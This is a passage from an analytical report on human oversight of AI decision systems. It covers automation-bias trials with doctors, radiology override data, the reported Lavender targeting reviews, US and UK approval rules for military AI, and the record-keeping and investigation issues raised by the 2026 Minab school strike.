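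Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor received six fictitious cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors were offered advice that was free of errors, and the other half were offered advice into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, and those exposed to the flawed version reasoned significantly worse. These doctors surely knew that chatbots make mistakes, which casts doubt on how much Article 14 can achieve by making people aware of automation bias.

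*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It tested CORA, a language-model assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

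That is a large improvement on doctors alone. But the published counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time (so e was 12.5%), and the doctors would have scored higher by copying them. The doctors reached the right answer in about 34% of the cases CORA got wrong (c), and a wrong answer in about 10% of those it got right (f). At that error rate, review helps only if c is more than seven times f, and it was about three times as large.

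CORA's citations made doctors more likely to accept its answers, both right and wrong. Doctors who had been wrong switched to CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support CORA, but only 34.8% of the time if one did. The last figure rests on just 23 decisions, but it suggests that more information is not always a better check, particularly if the system that made the recommendation also chose the evidence. An officer who sees only the images that a targeting system has selected is in a similar position.

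Other trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches led to better results than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

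All these tests used written cases, in which the AI receives the same facts as the doctor. In a clinic, a doctor can notice that a patient is sweating or hiding something, and may also be more careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. In an analysis of the doctors' notes, those written with the chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from those written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

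### Overrides in working hospitals

The World Economic Forum article presents a more favourable picture of human review, citing a study in which radiologists rarely overrode an AI tool and were usually right when they did. Northwell Health, a US hospital system, carried out the study, which was published in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the researchers examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, over 18 months. Software from the company Aidoc agreed with the radiologists on 97.8% of the scans. When they disagreed, the radiologist was right in 86% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of disagreement.

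The radiologists and the software disagreed on about 715 scans, and the radiologists were probably right on more than 600 of them. People clearly improved accuracy on those scans. But the radiologist may have formed a view before looking at the software's, so not every disagreement was necessarily an override. Comparing the two readings also can't reveal clots that both missed, which are the errors that automation bias would produce.

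*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of a similar tool, with more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

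The fall in rejections might mean that radiologists had learned the tool's strengths, or that they were checking less carefully. Stable mortality is reassuring, but it is a crude measure that could miss harm to a few patients. The follow-up scans reflect less well on the radiologists than the Northwell figures do. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that when radiologists had overruled the AI to diagnose a clot, 54% of later scans within 30 days showed none. Treatment may have dissolved some of those clots, so this doesn't prove that the radiologists were wrong.

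### Lavender and the 20 seconds

No comparable data exist for strikes. The best-known claim about review time in war comes from Abraham's 2024 report on the Israeli system Lavender, for which he interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. He reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. He also reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

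The army denies this account. In statements The Cove quotes, it called the figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It has also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

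If the report is right, the officers did not have enough time. Participants in the aircraft experiment had less than 20 seconds, but they only needed to compare shapes. Judging whether a person belongs to an armed group requires reviewing messages, contacts and movements, which nobody could do in 20 seconds. According to the report, Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name as a fighter. Checking that the target is male would catch almost none of those errors. It would also reject almost no correct recommendations, so c and f would both be close to zero, and the final error rate would stay near 10% even though an officer would be responsible for each approval.

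The number of names helps explain why an army might allow 20-second reviews. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 21 ten-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,200 shifts at 20 minutes per name. An army that wants a real review therefore has to employ many more analysts or accept a shorter list.

If the army's account is right, analysts did a separate examination that must have taken much longer than 20 seconds. Records of how long the analysts spent, what evidence they opened and how many names they rejected could largely settle whether the account is right, but outsiders have not seen any. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the confidence levels commanders accepted mattered most, giving each officer more time would have helped only if they were free to apply a stricter standard.

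A minimum review time, such as five minutes per name, would be easy to enforce, but a bored officer could wait out the time without reviewing the name. Limiting how many recommendations each officer receives per shift would reduce the pressure itself, and commanders could still make an exception for defence against incoming fire.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, whose 2021 survey of laws on automated decisions was discussed earlier, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence shows people do badly. The rules create a false sense of security, because a government can justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the person who checks it instead of defending the system. If something goes wrong, that person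 becomes the "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame.

In the US, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider scores from COMPAS when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. But the company kept its method secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could examine how the tool had weighed the evidence. Leaving the final decision to judges made it easier to justify using a tool they could not properly check.

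Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would have to approve both findings before the agency could use the system.

One reply is that Green's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because whether oversight works depends on the task and the reviewer. People improved the results in the bird experiment and probably at Northwell. Green's proposal allows for this, since Green asks for evidence about each system. A stronger reply is that a person using AI should often be compared with the process that existed before. Chanda's doctors did worse than CORA alone but much better than they had without it. If the law or the public won't accept a machine deciding alone, a doctor with an imperfect tool may be the best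 option.

Human involvement can also matter for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain unusual circumstances to a person who can act on them. This is a good argument for review by an official who has time to listen and the power to change the outcome, but not for review by an officer who clicks after eight seconds.

Other scholars accept much of Green's diagnosis but would design better oversight to address it. Johann Laux (2024) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes safeguards such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, since it can't deal with every risk. The AI Act partly follows this approach by combining Article 14 with requirements for testing, data quality and documentation. Green's criticism applies more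 strongly to laws that offer few protections once a human has taken part.

None of these replies refutes his demand for evidence. But the agency that wants the system would usually produce that evidence, and calm volunteers in a trial may perform better than tired staff. An independent tester could reduce both problems by mixing known errors into the recommendations during an ordinary working week. The tester could then estimate c and f for the people who will do the job by counting how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

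## Approval before a system is used

A human reviewer has fewer errors to catch if the system was good when it arrived, so armed forces try to establish its quality before anyone relies on it. Approval normally has several stages. Lawyers check whether forces could lawfully use the system, and engineers test it. Senior officials then decide whether to accept it and on what conditions, such as where units may use it and against which targets. Testing should be complete before officials decide, because otherwise they must rely almost entirely on the supplier's claims. If the system or its use later changes, it should go through some or all of these stages again.

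### What the US directive covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out an approval process for weapons. It applies to the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a ship someone has picked out. Both kinds need a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

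The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, or any system that is not a weapon. It also binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, so it would not govern an armed drone that the CIA operated without the department.

Most autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. Two of them, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same for both reviews. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to some news reports, these rules do not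 ban lethal autonomous weapons.

### A hypothetical drone

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that circles over a stretch of desert for an hour, recognises enemy rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. Under the directive, this drone is not semi-autonomous, even if an operator has selected "rocket launchers in this area" as the target, because that is not a specific target group. Such a group has to be something like a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or model of vehicle. Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bounded a group must be. That is a fair complaint about its example of tanks that scatter after the launch, but the definition is clear enough to exclude this drone.

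The first approval comes fairly late. For a major programme, formal development begins after engineers have matured the technology, so the company may already have flown prototypes. The three officials must verify seven points, mostly about the design and the plans. The drone must keep to the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. Its design must account for the risk to things that are not targets, such as a fuel lorry with an outline similar to a target's. There must also be a preliminary legal review and plans for tests under realistic conditions, which here would include decoys and jamming.

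At the second review, the officials check results rather than plans. Tests must have assessed how the drone performs, and the army must have shown that its controls, training and tactics let people exercise the judgment the directive calls for. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must be watching for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail, and the lawyers must have finished their own review.

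The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, but the three officials could approve the drone without recording how many mistaken strikes on fuel lorries they would accept.

After approval, commanders must use the drone in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval. If the army tested it only in the desert, a commander who sends it over a town is probably breaking the directive. If the army wants to add radars to the drone's targets, and the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, the drone needs both senior reviews again.

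### Exemptions and waivers

The company could avoid the senior review by having the drone send a picture of each launcher to an operator, who decides whether to attack it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, provided they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. Because of the word "intended", the exemption might cover a drone that can attack alone if its buyer states that nobody means to use it that way.

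Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt:

- Weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, never people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer that picks its own targets.

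The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The case for exempting defensive weapons is strong when missiles are heading for a crewed ship, but weaker when an uncrewed vehicle is under attack, because losing a robot is a smaller harm than shooting down the wrong aircraft.

Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The directive also calls for the department to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, which gives an inspector a record to check.

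In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole. The waiver covers only the senior review, since the duties to test weapons and examine their legality appear elsewhere in the directive. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require officials to review the weapon once the emergency has passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

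There is little evidence on how well the senior review works. CSIS described it as "incredibly rigorous", but in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Before the 2023 update, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process. DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon said little about reviews under the new text, and the Pentagon still said little in 2026.

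Perhaps no weapon needed the review, because the exemptions cover most of what the services wanted. The review may also have deterred the services. Some leaders in the department saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether the review would stop a bad weapon. The Pentagon must now report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could begin to answer the question if legislators publish any part of them.

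### Targeting software falls outside

The company might also sell the drone's recognition model separately, as software that scans satellite images at headquarters and recommends launchers to strike. Very different requirements would then apply to the same model, with the same errors.

| Use of the model | How the directive treats it | Senior review | Testing and legal review under the directive |
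|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds and attacks launchers by itself | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding | Yes |
| The drone attacks a launcher that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Exempt autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
| Headquarters software recommends launchers to an officer | Not a weapon system | No | No |

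The boundary is somewhat unclear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to point out possible targets to its operator, so recommendation software built into a weapon has to pass that weapon's tests. A separate platform such as Maven, which serves many weapons at once, fits the definition less clearly. Just Security doubts that the directive's categories fit AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

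This is the directive's most serious omission. A faulty drone might attack a few wrong vehicles before someone grounds it, while a faulty recommendation system can mislead every unit that relies on it. An officer decides whether to act on the software's recommendation, but the experiments on human review give no reason to treat that officer as a substitute for testing. Other Pentagon policies on AI apply to the software, but they do not require these checks.

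### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The new text must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, and these aims could conflict.

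A separate provision may matter more for targeting software. It orders a policy on AI in all national security systems, also within 90 days. The policy should match the civilian rules in Memorandum M-25-21 where appropriate. Those rules require testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. A host country might then withdraw permission for American bases or flights, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack. Gallego's argument is shrewder than a general appeal to caution because he presents poor testing as a military weakness.

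Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the recommendations of decision-support systems, a question that goes beyond the 2023 text. He also asked whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff working to prevent civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* also reported the letter. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

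No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so we cannot say what it changes or whether Gallego's fears were justified. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know more than the public.

In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027 and may get its own powers to buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting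 weapons for review. If the new command buys its own drones, the rewritten directive will have to give it the same duty.

### How Britain approves military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 applies to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. It covers tools that propose courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, as well as language models used in personnel work, but not low-risk office software. Every project team must seek legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages. It must also assess the system's ethical risks, including physical harm, discrimination and unreliability.

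That assessment rates the risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The most serious cases can go to the ministry's top investment committee or to ministers, even if the project costs too little to reach them otherwise. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. Each of the ministry's main spending areas must also give a senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

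The British process is clearly better than the American one for the headquarters software that recommends rocket launchers, because the software has to go through it. The comparison is closer for the drone, since the US directive names the officials who must sign and lists what they must verify, whereas JSP 936 relies more on the rating and the people who calculate it. JSP 936 also lets projects adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

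The rating has a weakness similar to that of Canada's deduction for safeguards. It measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". If the main control on a targeting tool is an officer who checks each recommendation, the rating is based on the officer catching the errors. A project could therefore get a lower rating, and a more junior approver, because of a check whose effectiveness nobody has measured. The ministry could fix this by crediting human review only with the share of errors that reviewers caught in trials.

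### Article 36 and the dispute over decision support

The British process is based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has no such treaty duty, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons. The protocol does not prescribe a procedure, create an outside body to check the reviews or require states to publish them, and most states that carry out reviews do not release the results.

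The lawyers need different evidence when a weapon uses AI. They can judge a new bullet largely from the wounds it causes, but the lawfulness of the launcher-hunting drone depends on how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and in what surroundings. They therefore cannot finish their review until the engineers have test results. The US directive sensibly asks for a preliminary legal review at the first gate and a complete one at the second.

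Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Some argue that it doesn't, because the software itself injures nobody. They note that commanders have long relied on maps, radar and intelligence reports without a weapons review, and that the law already regulates the attack itself, including by requiring the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. They also argue that reviewing every tool that informs an attack would leave the few lawyers who do this work little time to review weapons.

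The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 review should extend to AI decision-support systems. The article covers any new "means or method of warfare", which is broader than "weapon", and a system like Lavender can change how an army fights as much as a new missile does. Commanders must also verify targets, but they cannot test a model in the middle of a battle. Someone has to examine it beforehand to discover whether it confuses people who share a name.

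The second position is much more persuasive for software that singles out a person or object to attack than for software that forecasts fuel consumption. A state could draw a line between the two before the treaty question is settled. Britain has in effect gone further, since JSP 936 requires legal advice for all the AI it covers. But advice on a project may not amount to a formal determination that a system is lawful, and a supplier would still have an incentive to describe a targeting tool as only an analysis tool.

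### Why an approval goes out of date

An AI system may change in the months after it passes its tests, whereas a rifle stays much the same. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) mainly criticises the nine-step scale that the Pentagon uses to rate how mature a technology is. A model can reach step seven, a working prototype in realistic conditions, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model that recognises vehicles well in clear weather may fail in fog. Mechanical parts, by contrast, tend to fail in repeatable ways.

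Browne and Bailey propose adding five gates: whether the system does what commanders intend, whether test evidence justifies confidence in it, whether the organisation can govern it, whether its data are good enough, and whether its users are ready. They concede that measuring the first is partly a matter of judgment. They also argue that retraining or drift can make a system that was ready at deployment "un-ready" later if oversight does not continue.

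Retraining makes more work for testers because results from the old model do not automatically apply to the new one. If a system makes an error in a fraction p of cases, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, testers need that chance to be under 5% when p is 1%, which takes 299 consecutive trials without an error. For an error rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995. These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. An army that receives a new model every month would have to repeat the trials every month or rely on weaker evidence.

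A system can also get worse while its software stays the same. If the enemy starts covering launchers with farm tarpaulins, a drone that found 95% of them in testing might find only half. Outdated records can also cause errors, as they reportedly did in the strike on the girls' school in Iran.

Changes to settings are easier to overlook, because lowering a confidence threshold does not change the model. The US directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. It does not mention thresholds, so whether lowering one requires a new review depends on what the officials approved. A lower threshold would fall outside an approval for "attacks on launchers scored above 0.90", but might not fall outside one for "attacks on launchers".

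### What should trigger a fresh review

Repeating the full review after every change would also do harm. The US directive requires proof that engineers can correct a weapon's behaviour quickly, yet a large enough correction could need two rounds of senior approval. Units might then keep using a version with a known fault while they waited for approval.

Civilian regulators partly address the problem of systems that change after approval by allowing some changes to be approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new application. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes in a system that keeps learning if its provider specified them at the first assessment.

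For the drone, such a plan might allow engineers to retrain the model on new pictures of the same launchers. Testers would then run the new version on images that the supplier has never seen. It would have to find at least as many launchers as the approved version and mistake no more lorries for launchers. Testers would need to replace the images regularly, because repeated retraining can produce a model that performs better on the test than on the battlefield.

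The table combines existing triggers with some additions. The responses are suggestions, not current law.

| Change | Existing rule | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of target, mission or surroundings | US directive: new senior review if the difference is substantial | Return to the first gate |
| Retrained or replaced model | US directive: retest, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially | Full retest, with new sign-off unless an approved plan covers the change |
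| New threshold or data source | JSP 936: new risk assessment if a material change affects the overall risk | Retest the affected function; the office that holds the decision signs |
| Less human involvement than before | JSP 936: re-examine control and accountability | Return to the first gate |
| Behaviour outside acceptable limits | JSP 936: take the system out of use until reviewed | Suspend at once |
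| A year without any of these | None for individual systems | Retest on recent data or let the approval lapse |

Several updates that are each too minor to count as substantial can add up to a different system, so testers should compare each version with the one that officials last approved, not with the one before it. They can do this only if the government knows about every change. The White House memorandum helps because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

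Someone also has to decide whether a change is substantial. Under the US directive, the service that owns the weapon must submit it for review, and if the service asks, a working group of officials advises on whether review is needed. The service usually wants the update soon, so it has a reason not to ask. An independent test office would be better placed to make that decision if it automatically received every change and could hold back a new version until it had run its own tests.

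## Records, review and redress after a decision

An approved system will still make mistakes, and someone has to be able to work out afterwards why a decision went wrong. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the officer who approved its recommendation may not remember the case, having cleared hundreds of others the same day.

### What a record has to contain

A useful record must include the model's version and settings, the inputs and their age, the recommendation and its confidence score, the person who decided, how long they took, and their reasons for accepting or overriding the advice. Where a decision calls for judgment, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning, partly so that people can contest the outcome.

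The EU's AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep their logs for at least six months, which is a short time for a decision that someone may challenge years later.

The record below is invented. It concerns the suspected weapons store from the earlier example, after a change in the targeting system's threshold.

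| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3.2; threshold 0.80, lowered from 0.90 two days earlier by the division commander |
| Inputs | Satellite image, 19 months old; two intercepted calls, three days old; database entry last checked seven years ago |
| Recommendation | Strike; confidence 0.83 |
| Warning on screen | "Database entry overdue for review"; dismissed after nine seconds |
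| Person | Brigade commander (name logged); 460th case of a shift that began at 08:00 |
| Time spent | 39 seconds, from 14:07:22 to 14:08:01 |
| Evidence opened | Summary and satellite image, but not the calls |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "consistent with storage site" |

An investigator could learn from this log entry within an hour that the building scored 0.83 and would not have reached the commander under the old threshold. The entry also shows that the commander had averaged 48 seconds a case since the morning, which suggests that workload was a bigger problem than a lapse of attention at 14:07. If the rest of the log shows that every commander dismissed the same warning every time, the warning was no longer effective.

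The investigator could also run the saved version of the model on a current image. If the score falls to 0.30, the old image probably caused the error. If it stays at 0.83, the model probably can't distinguish a weapons store from whatever the building really is.

Such a record does not necessarily show how long the commander thought about the decision, because they may have discussed the building with an analyst an hour before the 39 seconds on screen. The stated reason, "Consistent with storage site", would fit almost any large shed. A form that made the commander select the evidence they relied on would produce better reasons. A language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so the log has to keep the original output. It also has to include rejected recommendations, or nobody can tell whether reviewers reject the bad ones. Someone outside the brigade should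 hold the log, so that the brigade cannot edit it.

### Four kinds of review

| Review | What starts it | Who should run it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sampling | A random draw, with extra cases where data were old or approval was very fast | A quality team outside the deciding unit | Errors that nobody complained about |
| Incident investigation | Serious harm or a near miss | Investigators from outside the chain of command | Why one decision went wrong |
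| Appeal | A request from the person affected | An official or tribunal able to change the outcome | Facts that the system or the officer lacked |
| Outside audit | A timetable, or a request from the legislature | An auditor-general, inspector general or regulator | Unlawful methods, and failures in the other reviews |

A random sample of decisions must be large enough to catch errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling because many people who could win never appeal, and others, such as the targets of air strikes, have no chance to appeal.

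The person who made the decision should not run any of these reviews, though they can correct a typing error. An officer who approved a strike has a career to protect and has already found the evidence convincing. The reviewer also needs sources that the first officer didn't have, as does a second officer checking a strike before it happens.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the missile hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, and killed at least 175 people. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children.

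The school stood on land that once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. A preliminary US assessment concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school, although President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

The UN mission rejected the idea that the missile had been meant for the base and struck the school by accident. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Officials have told the press that old intelligence was to blame, which does not necessarily conflict with the mission's findings. Officers could have aimed at that exact building without knowing it was a school, and the legal question would then be whether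 they did enough to check.

Three sources told CNN in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. Yuan (2026), who retold CNN's report in Chinese for the news agency Xinhua, names MIDB and MARS as the databases that carried the warnings. Under pressure from the Pentagon, analysts had first updated the entries for the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and many lower-priority entries still relied on old data when the war began. An image from December 2025 showed people playing in the school's yard.

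Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a longer Bloomberg investigation, published in September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The civilian-harm prevention team at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Erfan's headline goes further than the findings, which include reliance on AI as one of several causes.

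The administration chose to make the staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025, although all the top commanders whom Hegseth polled had wanted to keep it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

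### What the companies and the Pentagon have disclosed

Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had probably put the compound on a target list compiled over decades, and that others would have checked it again in the last day or two. His sources thought AI might have prevented the mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Both accounts could be right if Maven based its recommendation on a list that already contained the human error. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

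Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This shows that such a check was feasible, but it does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

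Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, which Albergotti says scanned and summarised documents. The Next Web reported (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026) that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. It is plausible that he didn't know, because Anthropic can't see what the military types into its deployed models. Only the government and the contractors who run its systems could have the logs.

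The Pentagon has released almost nothing. The military usually assesses the results of a notable strike in three stages. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that analysts finished the first two within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said that both could have run at the same time.

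That investigation shows why independence has to cover the report as well as the investigator. The Pentagon sensibly chose a general from outside Central Command to investigate. But after the general submitted a report in April, Central Command, whose own strike was under investigation, held on to it. The official said this was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demands from Congress in July, and Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

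The Defense Intelligence Agency also had reason to be cautious. In 2025 its third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who saw this may hesitate to volunteer another unwelcome finding.

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The hearing appears to be *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write legislation. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Their warning fits the published accounts of Minab, but none represented the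 Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not establish what happened in the targeting process.

### Data, software or people

| Possible failure | Reported so far | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database still listed the school as part of a military site | The entry's full history, including who last checked it and what became of the 2019 correction |
| Software | Maven recommended the site and did not flag the old intelligence | Maven's version, the data it drew on, its output and exactly what appeared on screen |
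| Human checking | Commanders set warnings aside, and later reviewers missed the school | Names, times, files opened and reasons, with any orders about deadlines |

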